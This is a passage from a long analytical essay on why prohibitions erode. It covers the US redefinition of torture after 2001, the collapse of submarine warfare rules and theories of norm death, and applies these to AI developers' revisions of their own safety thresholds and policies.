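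The committee has the stronger case in this dispute because the CIA's claim was so specific. The agency had said that the techniques led detainees to provide vital information that it could not have obtained any other way. John Brennan, the CIA's director in 2014, defended the intelligence but called the link between it and the techniques "unknowable". If he was right, the agency should not have presented that link to the Justice Department as fact.

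The dispute also shows how far the norm had slipped. A prohibition without exceptions applies whether or not torture works, but Schmidt and Sikkink complain in *Partners in Crime* that the American debate focused narrowly on whether the programme worked.

### The ticking bomb

The best-known argument for an exception is based on a hypothetical case in which a captured terrorist has hidden a bomb that will soon kill thousands of people, and torture would make him reveal its location in time. In a volume edited by Clucas, Johnstone and Ward (2008), the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff argues that torture in such a case is justified as a kind of self-defence, because the terrorist is responsible for the threat and could end his own suffering by speaking. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed that judges issue torture warrants, arguing that officials would torture in such an emergency anyway and ought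 to do it on the record.

One reply to the ticking-bomb argument is that such cases hardly ever occur. Feinstein reported that her committee "never found an example of this hypothetical ticking timebomb scenario" in the CIA's records. The scenario also assumes that the interrogators are right about whom they hold and what he knows. Abu Zubaydah's interrogators told the Justice Department that they were certain he was withholding information about planned attacks, but the committee found this claim inaccurate. At least 26 of the CIA's 119 detainees did not meet the agency's own standard for detention.

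Another reply grants the imagined case but objects to making a rule for it. Torture that works within hours would need practised interrogators, approved methods and a place to use them. Once a government has these, the people who run them have reasons to find more cases for torture. Steinhoff thinks a country could legalize defensive torture without building an institution around it. In *Legitimating Torture*, Lang (2017) replies that legalization is already a minimal institution, at risk of "further entrenchment and growth".

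The CIA's programme grew this way. The CIA paid $81 million to a company the two psychologists formed in 2005, and by 2008 contractors made up 85 percent of the detention and interrogation workforce. The psychologists also judged whether detainees, including some they were interrogating themselves, were fit for more of the treatment.

In 1987 an official commission in Israel allowed the country's security service to use "a moderate measure of physical pressure" on terrorism suspects, partly by appeal to the ticking-bomb scenario. By the late 1990s the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem estimated that interrogators were using such methods on most of the Palestinians they questioned. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the service had no authority to use them, but left individual interrogators free to plead necessity if prosecuted.

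The two cases meet Volokh's test for a slippery slope, because the first step creates staff, methods and legal opinions that make the next step easier, though two cases can't prove that every exception would spread. Some philosophers who would excuse torture in a true emergency still want the law to forbid it absolutely, so that anyone who tortures has to justify it in court, but this depends on somebody bringing the case.

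### Polls

Most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, according to polls from 2001 to 2009 collected by the political scientist Paul Gronke and colleagues, so the government was not following majority opinion when it adopted torture. A majority in favour first appeared in 2009, after President Obama had ended the interrogation programme. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share who said that torturing suspected terrorists for important information was often or sometimes justified rose from 43 percent in 2004 to 53 percent in 2011. In early 2017 Pew asked a different question, and 48 percent said that torture was acceptable in some circumstances.

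In *How Norms Die* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014), the philosopher Christopher Kutz takes such polls as the best evidence that the norm against torture is probably dead in the United States. The timing suggests that official conduct changed public opinion more than the reverse. Former officials publicly defended the techniques as effective, and torture became a partisan issue. But Congress passed its strictest limits on interrogation in 2015, when about half the public supported torture, so polls are a poor guide to what lawmakers will do.

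### What other countries did

After the United States, the world's most powerful country, redefined torture, other countries might have followed. Schmidt and Sikkink looked for signs of this in treaty records, leaked American diplomatic cables and a database that scores countries' use of torture from 0 (none reported) to 2 (systematic).

They found little change worldwide. No state withdrew from the treaties against torture, and the Convention had 162 members by 2017. Average torture scores rose mostly in the 1980s and stayed about level after 2000. European governments protested, at first in private, and some made cooperation harder. Dutch ministers worried that prisoners taken by their troops might end up in Guantanamo, which helped delay a deployment to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years.

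The 40 countries that actively helped the CIA by assisting in kidnappings, hosting secret prisons or torturing detainees for it did worse. Before 2001 their scores did not differ significantly from those of other countries, but afterwards they had more reported torture, except for the democracies among them. Schmidt and Sikkink think that working with the CIA signalled to the other governments that they could use torture. In 2006 Gambia, which had let the Americans take two men from its territory, arrested at least 28 people after an alleged coup attempt and tortured some of them. The speaker of its parliament told an American official that "the world is different since 9/11" and compared his country's policies with Guantanamo.

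This does not show that cooperation caused the increase. Governments that faced insurgents or coup plots had their own reasons both to help the CIA and to torture people. Schmidt and Sikkink considered whether closer scrutiny of the CIA's partners explained the higher scores, and thought it unlikely. European investigators published findings about European countries, but the jump in 2006 and 2007 came almost entirely from countries outside Europe.

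### A dying norm or a failed revision

In *Norm regress*, McKeown argues that members of the Bush administration were "norm revisionists" who set out to change the norm against torture, and that it was slowly dying as a result. This in effect reverses Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle of norms, since the committed advocates are now officials who want to remove a standard. Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012) quotes his comparison with the campaign to ban landmines. The campaigners turned a security issue into a humanitarian one, and the administration did the reverse with torture. The post praises the idea but asks for causal evidence.

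Keating (2014), in *Contesting the International Illegitimacy of Torture*, argues by contrast that the administration failed to make its position legitimate outside the United States. Other states' cooperation with the CIA seems to count against him, but Keating (2016), in *The anti-torture norm and cooperation in the CIA black site programme*, replies that scholars had looked only at whether states cooperated, not how. The Senate's evidence helps his case, since exposure or pressure from the host government forced the CIA to move its detainees out of all but one of the countries where it had set up a prison.

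International bodies also restated the rule more firmly: the UN Committee against Torture affirmed that the prohibition is absolute. Political scientist Max Lesch traces this sharper wording to the committee's earlier dealings with Israeli and American interrogation methods. Keating is therefore more convincing than McKeown about other governments. McKeown was right that the norm had weakened inside the United States, but "death" is too strong a word given what American lawmakers did next.

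### New laws and no trials

| Change | What it did | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Detainee Treatment Act, 2005 | Banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody; limited the military to methods in the Army's interrogation manual | The CIA could go beyond the manual; officials who had relied on legal advice gained a defence |
| Executive order, January 2009 | Applied the manual to every agency and closed the CIA's prisons | A later president could cancel it |
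| Defence authorization act, November 2015 | Put the limit to the manual into law and gave the Red Cross access to detainees | The Pentagon still writes the manual |

In 2008, Bush had vetoed an earlier attempt to bind the CIA to the manual. In her foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's study, Feinstein warned that a future president could undo Obama's order "with the stroke of a pen". The Senate voted 78 to 21 for the 2015 limit.

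Donald Trump campaigned on a promise to "bring back a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding". In 2017 his administration drafted an order to revive parts of the old policy, but he never issued it. Schmidt and Sikkink give much of the credit to resistance from the military and from Jim Mattis, the defense secretary, but the 2015 law would also have been an obstacle.

Punishment was much rarer than reform. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers over Abu Ghraib, and no officer went to prison. A court convicted one CIA contractor of beating an Afghan prisoner who later died. Attorney General Eric Holder said in 2009 that he would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith on the Justice Department's legal advice, and in 2012 he closed the last two CIA cases, both over prisoners' deaths, without charges. The department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that Yoo and Bybee had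 committed professional misconduct, but a senior official reduced this to "poor judgment". By then, Bybee had been a federal appeals judge for years. In 2018 Gina Haspel, who had overseen a secret prison and taken part in destroying the interrogation tapes, became director of the CIA.

Foreign courts did more. An Italian judge convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a man in Milan, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against several governments that had helped the CIA. The International Criminal Court authorized an investigation in 2020 that could have covered American torture in Afghanistan, but its prosecutor set that part aside the next year.

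Courts are still dealing with the consequences. In April 2025 a military judge at Guantanamo threw out the confession of a man accused of helping the 2001 hijackers, because CIA torture had tainted it. In January 2026 the BBC reported that Britain had agreed to pay a substantial sum to Abu Zubaydah, who had accused its intelligence services of complicity in his torture. He was still at Guantanamo, and the United States had never charged him.

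In March 2025 the United States sent about 250 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. Human Rights Watch later reported that guards there had tortured them. The 2015 law governs how Americans interrogate detainees and does not cover transfers to another government's custody, but the Convention forbids sending people to a country where they are likely to face torture.

### The same word with a smaller meaning

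A laboratory can refute a government that denies using sarin. When a government disputes what a word means, somebody with authority over the word has to refute it, and in 2002 the office with that authority was working for the people who wanted to use the techniques. American officials could go on condemning torture, and some no doubt meant it, because on their lawyers' reading the word no longer covered what interrogators were doing. Counting treaty members or official condemnations would have missed this kind of erosion entirely. (An AI company that narrows what counts as reaching a capability threshold could likewise keep its promise word for word.)

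Congress eventually made redefinition harder by limiting interrogators to the methods in a published manual, so a lawyer can't permit waterboarding by arguing about how much pain is severe. Officials' personal incentives have changed less. European officials resisted the CIA's requests partly because they expected to answer in court for complying. American officials can see from the programme that a memorandum was enough to protect those who relied on it, even when the government later withdrew it as wrong.

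## What makes a prohibition last

Legal backing can't fully explain why some prohibitions last. Torture was a crime in the United States in 2002, but American officials still found a way to do it. The United States has never accepted a general ban on using nuclear weapons, yet no president has used one since 1945. Political scientists have therefore compared cases to look for other explanations.

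Scholars disagree about how strong a norm is partly because they measure different things. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review of this research, they judge a norm by its legal standing, by how far states comply with it or by how widely states endorse it, and often reach competing conclusions. The American ban on torture in 2003 would look strong if judged by its legal standing but weak if judged by compliance.

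### Three rules in the Second World War

Political scientist Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) tries to rate a norm's strength without looking at whether states obeyed it in the war being studied, because using that obedience to rate the norm and then using the rating to explain the obedience would be circular. It instead rates norms by their *specificity* (how clearly they state what they forbid), *durability* (how long they have existed and how well they have survived challenges), and *concordance* (how widely governments accept them).

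Legro applied them to three limits that governments discussed between the world wars: limits on submarine attacks, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. The submarine rule was precise and widely accepted. The ban on gas looked weaker, because the United States and Japan had not ratified it and many other states reserved the right to retaliate. No treaty covered bombing from the air. Yet the submarine rule collapsed within a year, while the armies in Europe never used gas against each other.

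Legro found that the cultures of the armed forces were a better explanation. Germany's submarine arm had prepared to attack merchant shipping and Britain's air force had prepared to bomb cities, but no major army had organized itself around gas. The main objection is that culture and norms are hard to separate, since an army may neglect gas because it expects the ban to hold. Even so, his result is a reason not to judge a limit by its text and signatures.

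### How the submarine rule collapsed

Under the old law of the sea, a warship could stop an enemy merchant ship, search it and seize it, or sink it once the people aboard were safe. These "prize rules" suited surface ships, but a submarine had to surface to obey them, which gave up its main protection, and it had no room for prisoners. An article from the Naval Submarine League calls submarines under these rules a very inefficient way to attack trade, and describes how the stalemate on land in 1915 changed Germany's position.

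In February 1915, after Britain had declared the North Sea a war zone, Germany declared one around Britain, where its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning. In May, one sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people. American protests made Germany hold back for a time, but it resumed the campaign in February 1917, after its naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. The United States entered the war in April, and Germany lost.

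Governments then restored the rule. A 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol required a submarine to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking the ship, unless it resisted or refused to stop. By 1939, more than forty states, including Germany, had accepted this.

A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia*, against orders, on the day Britain entered the Second World War. Germany denied responsibility, and its navy forbade further attacks on passenger ships. But within seven weeks the navy had permitted attacks on ships that used their radios when stopped, then on unlit ships near Britain, and then on most enemy merchant ships without warning. Each step had a plausible defence, because Britain was arming its merchant ships and telling them to report submarines by radio, so they were arguably taking part in the fighting. In August 1940 Germany declared that it would sink any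 ship around Britain, including neutral ones.

Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* cites the historian Joel Holwitt's finding that the order came from an existing plan rather than directly from President Roosevelt. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 protocol. It did not base his sentence on those breaches, because the British and American navies had also sunk merchant ships without warning.

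The rule was clear, and breaking it in 1917 had badly hurt Germany, but it still failed because obeying it took away most of what made a submarine useful. Radios and armed merchant ships also gave each side reasons to say the rule no longer fitted the situation, and by 1942 no major naval power had an interest in enforcing it.

### When violations go unpunished

The political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn call such a collapse norm death. In 2012, they argued that a norm starts to erode when states break it and nobody punishes them. Their cases included the rules on submarines and mercenaries. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they used six case studies to examine why some challenges abolish a norm and others only narrow it.

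They argue that a challenge to a norm succeeds only if the challengers are stronger than the defenders. The result then depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. A vague norm in a stable setting survives with a narrower meaning, while a precise norm in a changing setting disappears because it can't be reinterpreted to fit. The submarine rule matches the second case, and the American redefinition of torture resembles the first.

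This seems to contradict Legro, who counts specificity as a strength. The nuclear taboo suggests that both can be right, because a clear limit lasts better if it does not rest on a fact that technology is likely to change. The submarine rule depended on merchant ships being unarmed and isolated. "No nuclear weapons" is just as precise, but it survived the invention of very small bombs because it never depended on a bomb's size.

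Punishment does not always determine whether a prohibition lasts. Iraq faced almost no punishment for gassing Iranian troops, yet governments agreed on a much stronger ban on chemical weapons a few years later. Punishment can also fail to save a rule, as it did with the limits on submarine warfare after 1917. An unpunished violation does the most damage when other states have reasons to copy it.

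### Disputes over a norm's meaning and over the norm itself

Governments constantly argue about norms, often without harming them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that the effect depends on the type of dispute. Disputes over whether a norm applies (*applicatory*) usually make it more exact, whereas disputes over whether it is right (*justificatory*) tend to weaken it, especially if they never stop. Eventually people break the norm and others no longer call it a violation.

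Their example of a harmless dispute is the responsibility to protect, which UN members adopted in 2005. It holds that a state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and that other states should step in if it fails. After a cyclone hit Myanmar in 2008 and its military rulers refused foreign aid, the French foreign minister wanted to invoke the principle. Other governments rejected the idea, which clarified that the principle did not generally cover natural disasters. States also disagreed about whether protecting civilians in Libya could justify overthrowing its government, but hardly any denied that the responsibility existed.

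The ban on commercial whaling, by contrast, weakened. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and the United States threatened to restrict fishing rights and seafood imports from countries that continued. By the end of the 1980s it had stopped. Campaigners had argued that nobody knew how many whales were left and that killing such intelligent animals was wrong. As estimates for some species improved, whaling countries said the first reason no longer applied and rejected the second. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the Commission and did the same in 2019. Before Japan resumed, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann had already described how the dispute had shifted to whether there should be a ban at all.

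A later comparison, *International Norm Disputes* (2023), extended the argument to six cases, including the torture ban and the transatlantic slave trade. It again found that norms weaken mainly when challengers attack their core claims. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from Within*, add that the setting of a dispute matters. Disputes over torture took place in human rights bodies that are not very hierarchical, which helped keep the disputes from spreading. The duty to prosecute international crimes belongs to a much more hierarchical system, where frustration built up.

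The objection to this theory is that a dispute over how a norm applies can be enough to undermine it. The Bush administration's lawyers left the ban on torture in place but narrowed the definition of torture, and the German navy moved towards unrestricted warfare through a series of arguments about which ships still counted as merchant ships. A norm can also go unchallenged because it requires so little. States could agree on a responsibility to protect while doing almost nothing for civilians in Syria.

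Charli Carpenter, writing on Duck of Minerva, suggests that a government may harm a norm more by claiming it does not apply than by breaking it and denying the breach. Campaigners who press a government to explain a doubtful practice could therefore lead it to claim openly that it has the right to continue. The risk is real, but the secret torture memorandum was withdrawn soon after it became public. Forcing a government to state its position helps if the norm's defenders are strong enough to reject that position.

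### Whether norms die at all

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue that this literature exaggerates how often norms die. They re-examined four norms that had supposedly died: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm that states should declare war before fighting. In their view, these norms became obsolete, changed or were replaced by others, but did not vanish. Compliance rises and falls, and a norm that looks dead in one decade may return in a later one.

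They attribute this resilience to the wider structures that norms belong to. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article by Carmen Wunderlich* presents a related argument by Wunderlich and Jeffrey Lantis that a cluster of connected norms can protect each norm in it if the cluster is cohesive and backed by institutions and law. For instance, someone who wanted to legalize torture would also have to deal with the laws of war, the law on confessions and the rules against deporting people to torturers.

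The history of submarine warfare both supports this argument and shows its weakness. The 1936 protocol was never repealed, and modern statements of the law of naval warfare still hold submarines to the same rules as surface ships. They also allow attacks on merchant ships that are armed, sail in a military convoy or help an enemy's intelligence system, so the rule partly survived. But Percy and Sandholtz count a rule as dead only if it has ceased to exist in any form. By that very demanding test, a rule can be alive and still protect nobody for the length of a world war. A more useful test for an AI red line is whether it still stops people who have a reason to cross it.

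### Seven conditions and three cases

These studies and the earlier cases suggest seven conditions that help a prohibition last: a bright line, detectable violations, reliable attribution, serious consequences for violators, backing in domestic law, a constituency that defends the rule, and little benefit from breaking it.

| Condition | Nuclear use | Chemical weapons | Torture by the US after 2001 | Where the condition fails to predict |
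|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No use in war since 1945 | Repeated violations; the ban survived and grew stricter | Violation through redefinition; stricter law later | |
| Bright line | Yes | Mostly, with disputes over tear gas | No; "severe" is a matter of degree | The submarine rule was clear and collapsed |
| Detectable violations | Yes, at once | Often for attacks, poorly for hidden stocks | Poorly, for years | Syria kept attacking after investigators confirmed its use of gas |
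| Attribution | Probably quick, but untested | Slow and politically disputed | Easy after disclosure | The US acknowledged its programme, and no senior official stood trial |
| Costly response | Expected to be severe, but untested | Uneven | Slight for officials | Iraq paid little, and the ban later grew stronger |
| Domestic law | Weak; an American president can order a strike | Strong in most member states | Strong on paper, but open to reinterpretation | The nuclear norm has lasted without it |
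| Constituency | Survivors, allies and most non-nuclear states | Most governments and a permanent inspectorate | Military lawyers, rights groups and some courts | American military lawyers objected and lost at first |
| Low benefit | Usually, though not always | Low against trained troops, higher against civilians | Believed high; the evidence was poor | The CIA acted on a benefit it could not show |

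Every condition has exceptions, and these cases can't show how much each one matters because there are more conditions than cases and the conditions affect each other. For example, a government responds more firmly to a violation it can prove. Researchers also tend to study famous prohibitions, which leaves out limits that disappeared before anyone thought them worth studying.

Some patterns are still worth taking seriously. A strong condition can make up for a weak one. The nuclear taboo depends little on domestic law because nobody could hide a violation, while the torture ban has needed a published list of permitted methods because its central term is vague. The expected benefit of a violation matters more than the actual benefit, since people decide before they know what they will gain. A high expected benefit is also the hardest condition to offset. The submarine rule failed even though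 it was clear, widely accepted and backed by a recent example of severe punishment.

### The case for learning from arms control

These findings are mostly about people who have promised restraint and then come under pressure, which also describes AI developers. An engineer who wants to release a model can use the same arguments about small steps and special cases as an officer who wants to sink a ship. The advantage of "none" over "only a few" comes from how people coordinate, so it should apply to prohibitions on AI as well as on weapons.

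Arms control has also covered private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to apply the ban to people and businesses under their jurisdiction. The American chemical industry's trade association supported the convention, and inspectors have since visited commercial plants thousands of times. Companies accepted these inspections even though they made legal products and had trade secrets to protect. The convention is probably the closest existing model for inspecting AI developers.

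A ban also does not always need a disaster first. Governments renounced gas shells in 1899, before any army had them, and banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before they became common. The nuclear taboo was weak in its first years too, so the weakness of today's AI norms does not prove they will stay weak.

### Where the analogy misleads

The nuclear taboo restrains leaders from using nuclear weapons without requiring states to give them up, and nine states still have them. Many AI red lines are much stricter because they forbid a system that *could* replicate itself or carry out a major cyberattack, which makes them more like disarmament than non-use. The Chemical Weapons Convention does ban possession, but a government that destroys its sarin loses nothing its economy needs. By contrast, a developer that removes a model's skill at finding security holes may also make it worse at fixing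 them.

The benefit of crossing the line is therefore much greater and more constant for AI. Leaders consider using nuclear weapons only a few times in a generation, but a company can earn money from a more capable model every day. In this respect the submarine rule is a better comparison than the nuclear taboo. Requiring submarines to surface removed their main advantage, and a red line could similarly remove most of what customers pay for.

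AI capability also keeps growing. Building a nuclear weapon still takes scarce material and a large industrial effort, which is partly why so few states have done it. A dangerous AI capability that only one laboratory has today may be available to many developers later, as methods spread and computing gets cheaper. Panke and Petersohn would expect a precise norm to do badly in such conditions. For example, a threshold stated as a test score could become obsolete long before the danger has passed.

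Some violations also can't be undone. The ban on chemical weapons recovered after Iraq's attacks partly because the attacks ended and inspectors destroyed the weapons. Nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them, so a norm against publishing them may fail at its purpose even if only a few developers violate it and the rest still comply. Suppose each developer able to publish a certain dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 such developers, the chance that none publishes that year is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. With 40, it is about 45 percent. These numbers are invented, but for any risk above zero, the chance that none publishes falls as the number of developers grows.

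Finally, AI has had no disaster comparable to the gas attacks at Ypres or the bombing of Hiroshima. The political scientists Tanisha Fazal and Seva Gunitsky (2017) link the rise and collapse of norms to sudden shocks that reorder the great powers. Both world wars brought large changes in the laws of war and in attitudes to colonialism. The 1899 ban on gas shells is a counterexample because it came before the catastrophe, but it is a discouraging one because it did not prevent it. A future AI disaster might strengthen a red line, but if the cause were unclear, it could just as easily start an argument about whether AI was responsible.

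The private companies that develop frontier AI face commercial pressure that armies don't, and they may relocate or sell to a government that wants the forbidden capability. But a national court can fine a company or order it to stop, which no court can reliably do to a nuclear power. Domestic law may therefore matter more for AI than it has for nuclear weapons.

The analogy with the nuclear taboo is most useful for finding weak points in a proposed limit. It gives much less reason to expect AI red lines to last as the taboo has, in good part because the taboo's boundary is simple and crossing it has rarely looked worthwhile.

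### Questions to ask of any AI red line

1. Could outsiders agree on whether someone had crossed it, and would their answer still make sense after several years of progress?
2. Who would discover a violation, how soon, and could they do it without the violator's help?
3. Who has the authority to say who was responsible, and can the accused or its allies block the finding?
4. What would happen to the violator, and would those imposing the penalty suffer for it too?
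5. Does a law contain the limit, and who decides what its key words mean?
6. Who would defend the line from inside the organization, and can they stop a decision or only object to it?
7. What do developers believe they would gain by crossing it?
8. If one developer crosses it, can anyone repair the damage?
9. What reason supports the line, and what new evidence would remove that reason?

The understanding between the American and Chinese leaders that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons meets some of the conditions for lasting but not others. Neither government has much to gain from letting an AI system launch missiles, and military commanders have their own reasons to keep the decision. But outsiders could not inspect the command systems, and "control" might come to mean that an officer has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation. The two governments will probably keep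 stating the understanding, but it could erode in practice, most likely because less and less human judgment comes to count as a human decision.

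## How companies have revised their own safety thresholds

Frontier AI developers wrote many of the limits they work under, so they can also change them. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own policies and have revised those too. Anthropic keeps its old versions online, so anyone can check which commitments it dropped or added, and when.

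### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to specific protections for models that reached defined levels of dangerous capability. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models of 2023 were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic would then need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, and would stop training if that protection wasn't ready, until it was.

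Anthropic's tests had to give a warning before a model became dangerous. The company planned to test whenever a model's effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to set each warning level at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could grow only fourfold before the next, so that test would detect it before it reached the danger threshold.

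This procedure lasted about a year. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer because nobody could predict it reliably. It also replaced preset tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. On its policy page, Anthropic admitted that its latest evaluations had been three days late and that some had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

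### What Anthropic dropped and what it added

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly pledged not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that pledge. Anthropic has since amended the policy four times, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

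| Clause | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay promised in two situations only | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others |
| Threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do the job of an entry-level remote researcher; a higher level for dramatic acceleration | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or a doubled pace of progress that AI plausibly caused and that seems likely to accelerate further |
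| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry | Unchanged |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months; a public roadmap of safety goals | At least 200 employees see the full report; a trust that oversees the company approves outside reviewers |

Anthropic's pledge to stop had always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how the exception widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was unconditional.

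Under the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises weaker safeguards than before and will add to them if others do more or if it has a clear lead. It previously promised strong safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them if others did less. An appendix on competitors lists two situations in which Anthropic will delay. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and clearly nobody else will soon. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them.

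Neither promise binds Anthropic in a close race with a careless competitor, because the first does not apply when the race is close and the second does not apply if even one developer is lax. This gap is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's commitment at Seoul in 2024 to hold back any model that it could not make safe enough.

Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had. Its Risk Reports must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and they cover some models it uses only internally. Anthropic says the goals in its safety roadmap are not "hard commitments", but it publicly grades itself on them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 target, when it finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards.

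### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025.

| Clause | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Only if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or lower | A model with High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
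| Further development | Only if the risk left after safeguards is "high" or lower | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Testing during training | At every doubling of effective compute | Frequent automated tests, with deeper ones where needed |
| Competitors | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

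In both versions of the rule on release, OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so the rule changed less than it seems to have. The clause on competitors is a bigger change. OpenAI says that before using the clause, it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

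Companies with such clauses could also lower each other's standards without any of them becoming the least careful. If one company lowers its standards to just above those of a careless rival, the next can lower its own to just above that new level. This is another moving baseline, set by competitors' practice instead of a company's own past.

Both companies have partly guarded against that problem by using fixed baselines. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological weapons measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, revised in May 2026, uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A new model therefore can't look harmless merely because last year's was nearly as dangerous.

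A company can also narrow a rule through interpretation, without revising it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against the model's own misbehavior that OpenAI's framework required at High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI's staff may well have meant this all along, but the company settled the meaning only when a model was ready for release.

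Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. When it revised the framework in February 2025, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic took much the same position a year later. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

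### The case for revising

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave on the day it released version 3.0 is that a pause by one company may make the world less safe. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do research on the most capable models. The overall danger depends on what all developers do, so a company can keep a promise about its own models without reducing that danger.

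The thresholds also proved much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model can help someone build a weapon. Laboratory trials might show this, and Anthropic supported one, but such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but announcing that it might have crossed one was unlikely to persuade them.

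Finally, some of the later safeguards may be impossible for a company to build alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought that would betray the purpose of the policy. Instead, it removed a promise openly and explained why, which counts strongly in its favour. The Bush administration's lawyers, by contrast, kept the word "torture" but narrowed its meaning.

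Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would impose enormous burdens on the company. They disliked the new version at first but came to prefer it to a promise to pause, which they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

### The charge of broken promises

Critics see that last observation as the problem. People make commitments in advance because they expect to be tempted later, and Anthropic gave this one up as its models approached the levels where keeping it would have become burdensome. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals and made a public pledge anyway, so competition in 2026 was no surprise. The pledge may have led employees to join and outsiders to trust the company. Williams and Freund, who accept most of Anthropic's reasoning, still fault the company for failing to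 correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others continued without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because of a forecast, which a pause could have helped to change. A leading company that stopped work and gave up revenue would have been far better evidence of danger than a report concluding that the risk was high but worth taking. Other companies had copied Anthropic's policy, so they might now follow its retreat without adopting its Risk Reports.

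Another weakness of the collective-action argument is that every developer can make it. If each of four companies continues because the other three will, all four continue, even if they would all rather stop. The argument may be correct for each company and still be a poor reason to abandon the promise, since promises are one way for companies to signal to each other that they would stop. The appendix on competitors is meant to preserve this signal, but it requires "strong evidence" about rivals who have good reason to keep their work secret.

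The critics are more convincing about what the pledge was for, and Anthropic is more convincing about whether it would have worked. Anthropic no longer has a red line on development in general, but it said so publicly, which makes the change closer to repeal than to erosion. Erosion better describes what happened to the threshold for automated research.

### When the tests stop working

If a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, that is good evidence that the model is not dangerous. Once a model passes, the test no longer provides that evidence, but the pass may not show that the model is dangerous either. Researchers call such a test saturated. If all the tests for a threshold are saturated, whether a model has crossed it becomes a matter of opinion, even though the threshold is still written down.

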